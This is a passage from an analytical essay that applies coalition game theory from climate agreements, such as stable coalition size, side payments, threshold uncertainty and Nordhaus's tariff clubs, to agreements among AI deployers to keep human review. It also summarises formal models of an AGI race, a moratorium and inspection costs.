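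Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, as Grabisch and colleagues summarize them, argue that a country thinking of leaving should work out who would leave next, rather than assume that the rest will stay together or that everything will collapse. Suppose each deployer expected departures to continue until only five members remained. A member of a group of eight gets $4 million and would leave, since an outsider to a group of five gets $5 million. A member of a group of nine already gets $5 million, so it would have no reason to leave. With this foresight, nine members could stay together, but only if every deployer believed that one departure would set off three more.

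### When deployers differ

A national health service and a small lender don't benefit equally from public trust in AI decisions or pay the same for review. Finus and McGinty show that some differences of this kind enlarge coalitions, although economists long assumed that they shrink coalitions because the members that do badly out of the bargain leave.

Their model has linear benefits and quadratic costs, like Barrett's worked example, but each party has its own share of the benefit, α, and its own cost parameter, β, which sets how steeply its costs rise. Without payments, member *i* stays if

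2β*ᵢ* × Σ(1/β*ⱼ*) ≥ (Σα*ⱼ* / α*ᵢ*)²,

where both sums run over the other members. If all *m* members are alike, the condition becomes 2(*m* − 1) ≥ (*m* − 1)², which holds for up to three members. A party with low costs does more of the work, since the coalition puts effort where it is cheapest. It will stay only if it also gets more of the benefit. If the low-cost parties get less of the benefit, stable coalitions have fewer than three members.

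In one of the paper's examples, all ten parties stay in the coalition without any payments. Two of them get 43 and 41 percent of the benefit, and their cost parameters are more than a thousand times lower than the others'. Full cooperation raises the total payoff by about half, a gain about 80 times as large as ten identical parties could achieve.

This coalition is large and valuable, but its size contributes little to its value. The two big parties supply 99.7 percent of the effort, and under the paper's formulas, an agreement between them alone would achieve more than 90 percent of the gain.

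In 2013, Pavlova and de Zeeuw found that large coalitions could form without payments, but Grabisch and colleagues report that this happened only when the coalitions included countries that contributed little to the common good. Finus and McGinty attribute the 2013 study's weak results to its use of only two types of country, which limits how unequal the countries can be. The coalition in their own example achieves far more, but most of its members also contribute almost nothing. A judge who sees a long list of signatories should therefore ask how many of them handle enough consequential decisions to matter.

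Payments permit large coalitions in many more cases. If members divide the proceeds so that each gets at least what it could get by leaving, all the parties will stay when the benefits are sufficiently concentrated. For example, it is enough for one party to get 65 percent of the benefit and another 30 percent, whatever each party's costs are. If all parties benefit equally, the stable coalition has three members even with payments and unequal costs.

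The explanation is that members share a saving, while outsiders get only the public benefit. A party acting alone adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it is worth to that party. Parties with unequal benefits therefore stop at different marginal costs, and a coalition can save money by moving effort to where an extra unit costs less. Among AI deployers, the equivalent would be one or two large companies with the most to lose from a public backlash paying smaller ones to review.

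### Changing the terms, the costs or the contract

Members could ask less of one another. Karp and Simon mention earlier research in which coalitions with modest aims do better than those that try to count every member's benefit in full. Barrett's worked example with ten countries shows why. Suppose each member gives the other members' benefits only two ninths of the weight it gives its own. All ten would then abate 120 units each, and if one left, the others would each cut back to about 111. A member would get 10,200 whether it stayed or left. The total payoff would be 102,000, compared with 57,200 for the ambitious treaty that only three countries join.

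All ten deployers would spend three minutes reviewing each case, rather than three spending three minutes and seven spending one. The scheme is weak because the members would all gain by raising the standard together, but a higher standard would tempt some to leave, so they would need a text that is hard to amend.

Karp and Simon also give a cost curve that would keep every party in the coalition. In Barrett's example, the cost of one more unit rises along a straight line. Karp and Simon make the line flatter beyond the level that a coalition of *N* − 1 parties would choose. All *N* parties will stay if the second stretch is at least (*N* − 2)² times flatter than the first, or 64 times flatter for ten deployers. At that slope, ten deployers would each spend 73 minutes on a case. None would leave, because the other nine would then cut their reviews to nine minutes.

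A review process seems unlikely to have a kink of that size in just that place. A coalition of three would also remain stable, so the deployers might never reach ten. In Karp and Simon's example of a choice between technologies, small changes in the cost figures can determine whether a large coalition holds.

In Battaglini and Harstad's model (*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, 2016), large coalitions can form because the treaty can fix countries' emissions but not their investments in green technology. This creates a hold-up problem. A country that has invested heavily can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more at the next negotiation. Expecting this, it invests less. A long agreement encourages investment by postponing that negotiation.

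Only large coalitions commit to long agreements. If one country stays out, the remaining members expect it to come back, so they sign a short agreement while they wait. The country that stayed out loses the benefits of the long agreement. Shortening the agreement suits the members, so this threat doesn't have the flaw that Barrett found in Grim. Battaglini and Harstad find that most countries would prefer to free-ride if the treaty could also fix investments.

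The effect depends on investments that take time. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023), in *Participation and duration of environmental agreements*, add a second clean technology that countries can install quickly. If this technology is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters and large coalitions don't form. Among AI deployers, the slow investment might be training specialist reviewers. A deployer that can hire competent reviewers from a contractor within weeks would lose little from a short agreement.

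A cost of leaving could also enlarge the coalition. Grabisch and colleagues work through an example with four countries, three of which suffer from pollution. If leaving costs nothing, the only stable coalitions are pairs of affected countries. If it costs at least 1.424, the coalition of all four is stable as well. The unaffected country gets 3.076 inside the full coalition and 4.5 outside, so the cost must offset a gain of 1.424, nearly a third of what that country would get by leaving.

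The pairs remain stable, however, because a cost of leaving does not attract outsiders. Grabisch and colleagues let countries join one at a time, with probabilities that depend on what each would gain. The process reaches the full coalition only 19 percent of the time. This happens only when the unaffected country joins first, and that country joins at all only because the model sets every payoff at zero before the first country joins. The cost of leaving could be a loss of reputation or a sum of money, but a sum of money is a penalty that somebody has to collect.

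### What to look for among AI deployers

A judge could look for evidence of the following conditions:

- The founders can bind themselves for several years, for example through contracts that courts will enforce, and have set money aside for deployers that join later.
- One or two deployers would bear most of the losses from an industry-wide scandal. Their market shares, insurance claims and past spending on review would help to show this.
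- After a departure, the remaining members would lower their own standard of review, and their customers and regulators would let them. Most deployers of medical or credit systems would probably fail this test.
- Good review needs staff and systems that take longer to build than a short agreement would last, and no contractor can supply them quickly.
- The deployers expect to be in the same business for years. One that is short of cash, or that expects a rival to take the whole market soon, has little reason to care about what the others will do later.

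## Estimating what AI deployers gain and lose by joining

The ten deployers' payoffs are invented, and the small-coalition paradox applies to real deployers only if their payoffs have a similar shape. Review affects a deployer's profits in three ways. It prevents some of the deployer's own errors, protects the trust that all deployers share, and can drive customers to rivals that don't review. The running example has counted only the shared benefit, $1 million to each deployer for every review, against a cost of $4 million.

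### The private benefit

A deployer's own review brings it $1 million of the shared benefit. If review also saved each deployer more than $3 million a year through fewer errors and lawsuits, all ten would review without any agreement.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that customers, liability law and regulation all give companies weaker incentives to make safe products in AI than in older industries. Their argument is about developers, but most of their reasons apply to deployers too. Customers can't easily tell how safe an AI system is, and the company may not know either. The harm often falls on someone other than the buyer. For example, when a court buys software to assess the risk posed by people awaiting trial, the software's biases harm the accused. Because a company can't pay out more than it has, liability gives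 it too little reason to guard against the largest disasters.

The private benefit therefore depends on the kind of decision. A patient whose brain bleed goes unnoticed can sue the hospital, but a rejected borrower may never learn that a person would have approved the loan. A judge could estimate the benefit for each kind from past compensation payments, insurers' discounts and the share of AI decisions that reviewers rightly overturn.

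Deployers may also undervalue benefits that arrive late. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. Unsafe development moves a company forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and pays more in every round. The company risks losing everything it has earned only after the race ends, and the risk depends on how often it chose unsafe development. Similarly, a deployer that drops review saves money this year, but the lawsuits may come years later.

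### Business lost to rivals

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, includes a scenario in which two companies dominate the market for general-purpose AI. Each can phase in automation, with guarantees for human workers, or automate as fast as possible. Both would do fairly well if both went slowly. But if only one did, its labor costs would be higher, and its rival could undercut its prices and take its clients. The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence that clients would leave, but it describes a loss that the running example has left out.

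Suppose that each outsider takes $200,000 of business a year from each member that reviews. When *z* deployers review, the payoffs in millions of dollars are:

- Member: −4 + *z* − 0.2(10 − *z*) = −6 + 1.2*z*
- Outsider: *z* + 0.2*z* = 1.2*z*

Five members would now only break even, because the five outsiders would take $1 million from each of them. Six members would gain $1.2 million each, so a coalition would need at least six members to gain, up from five.

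The advantage of staying out rises from $3 million to $4.8 million. A deployer that doesn't review still saves $4 million and gives up $1 million of shared benefit. It also takes $200,000 from each rival that reviews and avoids losing $200,000 to each rival that doesn't. With nine rivals, this adds $1.8 million, however many of them review.

| Members | Payoff to a member | If it left | Payoff to an outsider | If it joined |
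|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1.2 million |
| 6 | $1.2 million | $0 | $7.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 7 | $2.4 million | $7.2 million | $8.4 million | $3.6 million |
| 10 | $6 million | $10.8 million | – | – |

Six is also the stable size. (If deployers that only break even also reviewed, the stable size would rise from four to five instead.) In general, when each outsider takes *s* from each member, the stable size is the smallest whole number above (*c* + *sN*)/(*d* + *s*). If *s* were $1 million, at least eight deployers would have to review for any of them to gain.

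Business loss therefore enlarges the stable coalition to six members. The lost business only moves from one deployer to another, so it doesn't change the total payoff. Six reviews achieve 60 percent of the possible gain instead of 50 percent. But the agreement becomes harder to start, because a deployer that reviewed alone would lose $4.8 million a year instead of $3 million, and five willing founders would no longer be enough. Leaving also becomes more tempting. The sixth member stays only because it expects the other five to stop reviewing if it leaves. If a law or a contract obliged them to continue, it would leave and gain $6 million.

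Climate treaties face some of this problem too. Schmidt and colleagues gave fear of losing business to foreign competitors as one explanation for weak climate policy. But in Barrett's climate models, outsiders benefit only from the members' cleaner air and don't take their customers. In Barrett's worked example, new members also make membership more expensive for the others, whereas a deployer that joins stops taking business from the other members. A deployer loses $800,000 a year to outsiders in a coalition of six and nothing in a coalition of ten.

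The size of the loss depends on which deployers compete with each other. A hospital and a lender don't take each other's customers, and a tax authority has no rivals. Members can also gain business from outsiders if customers prefer decisions that a person has checked. If each member took more than about $333,000 a year from each outsider, every deployer would want to review and no agreement would be necessary. A judge should look at what happened to prices and customer numbers when deployers introduced or dropped review, rather than assume that review always drives customers away.

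The next table adds a private benefit to the example.

| Private benefit | Advantage of staying out, no business loss | Stable size | Advantage of staying out, with business loss | Stable size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3 million | 5 | $4.8 million | 6 |
| $2 million | $1 million | 3 | $2.8 million | 4 |
| $3.5 million | None | All review | $1.3 million | 3 |
| $5 million | None | All review | None | All review |

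With a private benefit of $3.5 million, deployers that didn't compete would all review voluntarily. Competition makes each of them want to stop, and an agreement without penalties would get only three to review again. Askell and colleagues describe the same effect among developers. When one company cuts safety spending to move faster, its rivals have a reason to do the same, even if each would have spent more without competition. They suggest that drug companies mostly avoid such a race because regulation, liability and market forces already make them pay for unsafe products.

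### How many players there are

Deployers can be tempted to stay out even without competition. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) draws on Schelling to argue that the temptation grows with the number of players, because each player gets less out of its own restraint. In the running example, suppose that a review always costs $4 million and brings $10 million in total, shared equally among all the deployers, and ignore business loss.

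| Deployers | Value of a review to each | Advantage of staying out | Stable size | Gain to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5 million | None | No agreement needed | – |
| 5 | $2 million | $2 million | 3 | $2 million |
| 10 | $1 million | $3 million | 5 | $1 million |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $3.99 million | 401 | $10,000 |

The coalition of 401 exists only in theory. It would hold only if every member believed that leaving would make the other 400 stop reviewing, and it would fail if review cost slightly more than everyone thought. The calculation from Barrett's model is useful for a handful of parties that watch one another, but it is much less useful when there are a thousand parties and they don't monitor each other.

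*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a situation closer to that of many deployers. In its model, competing firms decide how much work to automate. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts other firms as well as the one that dismissed them. Every firm can see this happening, yet they still automate more than they would if they decided jointly. The harm is lost spending rather than unreviewed decisions, but the lesson for deployers is similar, in that telling them how they harm one another won't by itself make them stop.

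An agreement among AI deployers could avoid these results by having fewer parties. A few governments could sign for all the deployers in their territory, or the few companies that build the leading models could agree to sell them only to customers that keep human review. Each party's departure would then matter more, which is closer to the five-player row. But a developer that imposed this condition could lose customers to one that didn't, which is the problem in *GT-HarmBench*. Governments would face the same problem if their industries competed with foreign deployers.

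### Models of the race to build AI

Most formal work on AI agreements concerns two states racing to build very powerful AI. Researchers disagree about whether that race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, consider two countries that are certain to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x* of being first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *H*. The result is a prisoner's dilemma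 when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *H*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and *x* is 30 percent. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 16. If the harm is less than 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is more than 16, each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it. This is a coordination game, in which the players want to make the same choice but could get stuck on the worse one. Acceleration by both countries is still stable because the model assumes that one country's acceleration causes the full harm, so the second adds no harm by accelerating too.

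In a repeated version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if steady development yields higher returns than racing until then. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a public backlash against accidents might slow a reckless country down, which would weaken the case for accelerating.

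Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The result depends on the size of the lead, the value of winning, uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, and above all the cost of losing control, which can exceed the value of a safe win. The paper identifies four strategic worlds:

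- Preemption: both states race.
- Trust: each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, but will race if it expects the other to race.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- Safe Harmony: both states pause, whatever they expect of each other.

Under the paper's formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty are in Preemption if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, in Trust up to about 8.9 times, and in Safe Harmony above that. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the first boundary to about 0.8 times. If the frontrunner's lead is large enough for it to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, the states are in Subversion when the harm from losing control is twice the value of winning.

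Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely because states increasingly fear losing control. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the new government AI safety institutes. This evidence suggests that concern has grown, but it doesn't show that any government considers losing control 1.6 times as bad as a victory would be good.

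An August 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler assumptions. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. A winner that keeps control of its AI gains as much as the loser loses, and a winner that loses control brings doom to both. If the other side pauses, building pays only when the probability of doom is below

1 / (1 + *r*),

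where *r* is how many times worse doom is than winning is good. With *r* equal to 1, the crossover is 50 percent. If doom is 9 times worse, it is 10 percent, and if doom is 99 times worse, it is 1 percent. Above the crossover, the race becomes a stag hunt, the name for a coordination game in which each hunter will go after the stag only if the other does too. One reader replied that some leaders might value winning about as much as they fear doom, for instance if they hoped that superintelligence would save them from aging and death. The crossover would then be near 50 percent again.

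The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any such agreement would be very unstable because a country could secretly race ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates what preventing this would take. Two countries agree to pause, but each prefers to advance in secret if nobody is checking. In Gan's illustrative figures, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances undetected and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Each would therefore pay at most 1.5 for inspection, the difference between both complying and both racing.

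A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, because a country caught in time gets a payoff of only 1.0 when the other country resumes the race. Inspectors must catch the cheat before it overtakes the paused leader, and a secret program needs less time to do so as computing power grows during the pause: 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Inspection therefore has to become more intense and more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than 1.5. The pause could last 31.8 months if inspection cost half as much, but the countries would never agree to it if inspection cost twice as much. Gan doesn't estimate the payoffs from data, so these dates illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts.

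### What carries over to deployers

As in the race models, when restraint by all deployers is stable, restraint by none is usually stable too, so they need some assurance about what the others will do. The exception in those models is Safe Harmony, in which each state pauses regardless of what it expects the other to do. Gan's limit on inspection costs also applies to deployers. In a coalition of five without business loss, each deployer gains $1 million a year. If inspection cost each of them $1.5 million, they would do better to stop reviewing, and the coalition would need a sixth member to be worthwhile.

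Other results apply less well to deployers. In the race models, a single reckless state can bring disaster on everyone, including itself, and fear of that disaster makes restraint stable. A lender that stops reviewing loan refusals usually adds a little to a shared harm and bears only part of it. A race to superintelligence also ends with a lasting advantage for the winner, whereas a bank can drop its reviewers this year and restore them next year. And the models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by the concentration of computing power and talent needed for superintelligence, but any hospital or bank can buy an AI system. They expect a moratorium to be rational in fewer cases with more players.

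The Subversion world may have a counterpart among deployers. A large bank with a reputation to protect might keep its reviewers while a new lender drops them to win customers. An agreement would then need to change the new lender's decision, and the large bank's signature would add little.

The deployers' situation would be closer to the race models if one company's scandal could destroy public trust in all of them. Suppose each of the ten deployers gets $10 million if all ten review and nothing if even one doesn't. Business loss aside, a deployer that dropped the review would save $4 million and lose $10 million, so all ten would keep reviewing if each trusted the others to do so.

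### When a known danger point makes cooperation stable

Barrett studied this possibility for climate tipping points in a 2013 paper. He showed that a treaty can get countries to avoid a catastrophic threshold if they know exactly where it lies and would gain a great deal by avoiding it, because each country knows that the catastrophe will happen if it fails to do its part.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when people don't know exactly how much their group must contribute to avoid a loss. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but everyone in the group lost €15 if its total fell short of a threshold. The threshold was 150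 chips in some groups, while in others a computer drew it at random from a range around 150 after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges.

Theory predicts that students will switch sharply from contributing to holding back once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 15.8 chips. Suppose a group is contributing enough to be safe wherever the threshold falls. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, because the chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, but risks losing €15. If the range is 10 chips wide, the risk is one in ten and the expected loss is €1.50, so the student contributes the chip. If the range is 20 chips wide, the risk is one in twenty and the expected loss is €0.75, so the student keeps it. The expected loss equals the saving at a width of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

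| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 treatment each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Beyond the dividing line, students still contributed more than the zero that theory predicts, but almost never enough to help. The last column shows that people mostly kept their pledges when doing so was in their interest and often broke them when it wasn't, and AI companies may treat their public promises the same way.

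An earlier experiment by the same authors, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not undermine cooperation. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies is the obstacle. Technological uncertainty has the opposite effect in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where it makes states more willing to pause because they are less sure that racing will win them the prize.

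Students in the 2014 experiment chose only once, whereas Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Each person started with $40 and stood to lose 90 percent of their remaining money if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Ninety percent of groups reached $120 when they knew that was the threshold, but only 30 percent did when it could be anything from $0 to $240. If players learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132, 70 percent of groups reached $120, although with ten groups in each treatment the improvement over 30 percent could be due to chance. A vaguer warning, that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, made little difference.

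Uncertainty isn't always this harmful. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports an experiment with 750 people in which uncertainty reduced contributions when groups had to give up about three quarters of their money to reach the average threshold, but not when they had to give up half. If the same is true of deployers, uncertainty would matter most where review is expensive.

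Suppose that public trust would collapse if too few of the ten deployers reviewed, and that a collapse would cost each of them $9 million on top of the payoffs already counted. If all ten knew that trust needed ten reviewers, none would stop, since a deployer would lose $9 million to gain $3 million, or $4.8 million with business loss. But if the number needed were equally likely to be anything from two to ten, one deployer's departure would cause a collapse only one time in nine. The expected loss would be $1 million, so each deployer would want to leave. The agreement could survive uncertainty over up to three possible numbers without business loss, but not even two with it, because a 50% chance of losing $9 million is an expected loss of $4.5 million, which is less than the $4.8 million gained by leaving.

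Nobody knows how many unreviewed decisions it would take to turn the public against AI in lending or medicine, and the number probably depends on which case reaches the newspapers. A general warning that carelessness will one day cause a backlash is therefore unlikely to keep deployers in an oversight agreement. A government could try to create a known threshold, for example by announcing that it would ban automated lending if any major lender stopped human review, but this would work only if lenders believed the threat.

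## Setting a penalty large enough to change the decision to join

In the running example, a deployer saves $3 million a year by staying out of the agreement, so it will join if staying out costs it more than that. The members could punish it by suspending their own reviews, but nine members would then lose $5 million each to punish one deployer. Nordhaus proposes punishing outsiders through a different part of the relationship, such as trade.

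### Penalties from inside and outside the game

Nordhaus calls a penalty internal if players can punish one another only by changing their moves in the game they are already playing. Members of a pollution agreement, for instance, might respond to a breach by polluting more. An external penalty comes from a different relationship between the players and changes the payoffs of the game. In Nordhaus's example, members of a treaty to protect whales put a duty on related imports from a country that refuses to cooperate, which punishes that country without killing any whales.

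Unlike a suspension of reviews, a tariff can target one country while the members go on cooperating. A small tariff can even benefit a large importer that charges it, because foreign sellers have to lower their prices when that country buys less.

Nordhaus's model for such an agreement is a club, a voluntary group whose members share a benefit and pay dues for it. A club works if the benefit is worth sharing, each member gains even after paying dues, members can exclude or penalize outsiders at little cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave. Members can't exclude outsiders from a stable climate or from public trust in AI decisions, but they can withhold access to their markets.

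### Why Nordhaus taxes all imports

Most earlier proposals for climate tariffs would tax the carbon content of imports. If members charged $25 for each ton of carbon dioxide at home, they would charge an importer $50 for a product whose manufacture emitted two tons. This protects the members' own industries from competitors that pay nothing for their emissions, but it does little to make other countries join. For example, coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but a carbon duty would hardly affect them because the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity.

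Later models support this judgment. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, calculate that if every government added the carbon border taxes that suited it best, global emissions would fall by a further 1.3 percent. That is 3.4 percent of the additional cut that an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. Industries that trade little produce more than 80 percent of the emissions from production, and border taxes can't reach them. A foreign firm also has no reason to cut its emissions if the tax depends on its industry's average.

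Carbon duties are also small. Producing a dollar's worth of goods typically emits about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a duty of $100 a ton would add about three cents to its price. Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, finds that the duty would have to be $1,250 a ton to replace a 50 percent tariff on all goods.

Nordhaus therefore proposes the same percentage tariff on everything members import from an outsider. The justification is that all of an outsider's emissions harm other countries, including those from goods it never exports. The tariff is also deliberately all-or-nothing. A country that does half of what the agreement requires still pays the full rate, so each country simply chooses whether to join.

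For AI deployers, the equivalent of a carbon duty would be a surcharge on each unreviewed decision that an outsider sells to a member's customers. The surcharge would have no effect on a hospital that uses AI only on its own patients. The equivalent of Nordhaus's tariff would apply to all of an outsider's business with members, whether or not it involved AI.

### How the C-DICE model works

To find out how large the tariff must be, Nordhaus built a model called C-DICE, short for Coalition Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. It divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, China, India and the European Union, and uses data on their output, emissions and trade centered on 2011. A member must charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide, through a tax or permits. An outsider charges only the low price in its own interest. Each region weighs the cost of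 cutting emissions, the climate damage it avoids, and its gains or losses from tariffs.

Nordhaus combined four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 percent, which gives 44 versions of the agreement. The carbon price always equals the assumed global damage from a ton of emissions, so the $100 cases assume more harmful climate change as well as a stricter agreement.

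These terms are fixed before anyone joins. In Nordhaus's simpler example of ten identical countries, a coalition of two would only double its members' low carbon price. In C-DICE, a region that joins must charge the full price, even if it is the only member.

The test of stability is also stricter than the one used for the ten deployers. A coalition is stable only if no group of regions could all gain by changing their status together. Fifteen regions can form 32,768 different coalitions, and comparing each with all the others would take about a billion steps. Nordhaus's program instead starts with one coalition and picks a random group of regions. Those in the coalition leave, those outside it join, and the program keeps the change if every region in the group gains. It repeats this until no group would gain or the same coalitions start to recur. It usually finds a stable coalition within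 100 rounds, and Nordhaus ran it for up to 50,000 as a check.

This procedure makes a large club easier to reach, because outsiders can join as a group even if none of them would join alone. Governments might find it hard to arrange to join as a group. Nordhaus also assumes that members pay each other nothing and that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs of their own.

### The choice facing the United States

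Nordhaus illustrates the calculation with the United States. In his example, all other high-income countries have joined, the carbon price is $25, and the tariff on outsiders is either zero or 4 percent.

| Billions of dollars a year | US joins | US stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Total with no tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Effect of a 4 percent tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
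| Total with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

With no tariff, joining costs the United States $8.2 billion a year. It spends $11.6 billion more on cutting emissions and gets back only $3.4 billion in avoided damage, because most of the benefit goes to other countries. With a 4 percent tariff, it gains $44.1 billion by joining.

Much of that gain comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would make by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. This income would disappear if everyone joined, so it can't give members a reason to stay in a complete club. But the United States would lose $15.6 billion as an outsider, nearly twice the $8.2 billion cost of joining, so the penalty alone would be enough to make joining worthwhile.

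A more demanding test is whether the last outsider would join. Nordhaus calculates that a 2 percent tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if every other region were a member. In the model, each ton of emissions always does the same damage, so the net cost of joining is still $8.2 billion no matter who else has joined. Even a 2 percent tariff would therefore be enough to make joining the less expensive choice.

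### Which agreements attract members

No region joins any of the agreements if the tariff is zero. With a tariff, the result depends heavily on the carbon price.

| Carbon price | Cut in emissions if all join | Tariff and membership |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Very low tariffs bring in all or most regions |
| $25 | 18% | 1 percent brings in nine regions, and 2 to 3 percent is enough for full membership |
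| $50 | 36% | About 5 percent achieves more than 90 percent of the possible gain, though two regions still stay out at 6 percent |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10 percent doesn't bring in every region |

The program found a stable coalition in 38 of the 44 cases. In the other six, it cycled among similar small groups. In one of those six, with a carbon price of $100 and a 9 percent tariff, the groups averaged about four members.

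A more demanding agreement can therefore achieve less. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price actually charged worldwide was lower when the agreement required $100 than when it required $50. At the higher price, most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining, and because so few members charged it, the tariff did little harm to those outside.

Regions that could cut emissions cheaply and traded a lot with other regions were the most likely to join. Across the 40 agreements with a tariff, Canada joined 88 percent of the time and the European Union 83 percent, but India only 53 percent and South Africa 45 percent. South Africa's economy produces a lot of carbon dioxide for its size, so it loses heavily whether it cuts its emissions or pays the tariff.

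Nordhaus also used the model to examine the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set binding limits on industrial countries' emissions. The simulations started with those countries as members and no tariff on outsiders. Every run ended with no members, and Nordhaus concluded that the treaty was doomed from the start.

The simulation is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. In the model, each government considers only its national income, and joining without a tariff costs it more than it gets back, so a collapse is hardly surprising. Nordhaus ran the simulation because real countries differ in ways that simple theory ignores, and some mixture of costs and damages might have kept a few of them together, but none did in this model. The result is consistent with the United States never ratifying the treaty, but it can't show that free-riding was the reason.

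### Why ambition has a ceiling

Stricter agreements need larger penalties because the cost of complying rises with the carbon price, while the harm done by a given tariff doesn't. Nordhaus gives the example of a large country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage. If a ton of emissions does $25 of damage worldwide, the country would set a carbon price of $2.50 on its own but must set one of $25 as a member. If a ton does $100 of damage, the country must raise its price from $10 to $100. That increase is four times as large, and because the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, joining costs sixteen times as much.

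The same relationship can be written as a formula. Let *P* be the carbon price, θ the country's share of the world's damage, and *KP*² the cost to the country of cutting emissions at that price. On its own it would charge θ*P* and spend *K*θ²*P*². Joining adds *KP*²(1 − θ²) to its costs and saves it 2*KP*²θ(1 − θ) in damage. The net cost of joining is the difference:

*KP*²(1 − θ)².

For the United States at $25, *KP*² is $11.9 billion and θ is about 0.16, so the formula gives $8.4 billion, close to Nordhaus's $8.2 billion. The next table extends Nordhaus's figure to the other carbon prices. The last column assumes that a lone outsider loses $5 billion for each percentage point of the tariff.

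| Carbon price | Net cost to the US of joining | Tariff that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | $2 billion | 0.4% |
| $25 | $8.2 billion | 1.6% |
| $50 | $33 billion | 6.6% |
| $100 | $131 billion | 26% |

These are rough figures for one country, but they show why a 10 percent tariff is more than enough at $25 and far too little at $100. The tariff needed at $100 is probably even higher than estimated here, because a high tariff reduces trade and leaves less to tax.

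The ceiling wouldn't exist if the penalty grew with the harm that outsiders do. At a carbon price of $25, the United States would emit about 800 million more tons a year as an outsider. This would cost other countries $16 billion, while a 2 percent tariff would cost the United States $10 billion. For all 15 regions together, the harm is $124 billion and the penalties are $102 billion. Nordhaus finds this match surprisingly good, but it depends on the carbon price. At $100, the harm would be about sixteen times as large, but a 2 percent tariff would cost outsiders no more than it does at $25.

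Nordhaus also tested how much his results depended on his assumptions. Varying the most profitable tariff rate for importers by a factor of six made almost no difference, and neither did dividing the climate damage differently among regions. But varying the cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three made a considerable difference at $50 and $100. Anyone setting a penalty for AI deployers should therefore put the most effort into estimating the deployers' compliance costs.

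### A larger club may need a lower carbon tax

Nordhaus set the carbon prices and tariffs and then observed which countries joined. Bourany instead searches for the combination of members, carbon tax and tariff that maximizes world welfare, given that countries can leave individually or in groups. A larger club covers more of the world's emissions than a small one but has to accept smaller cuts from each member.

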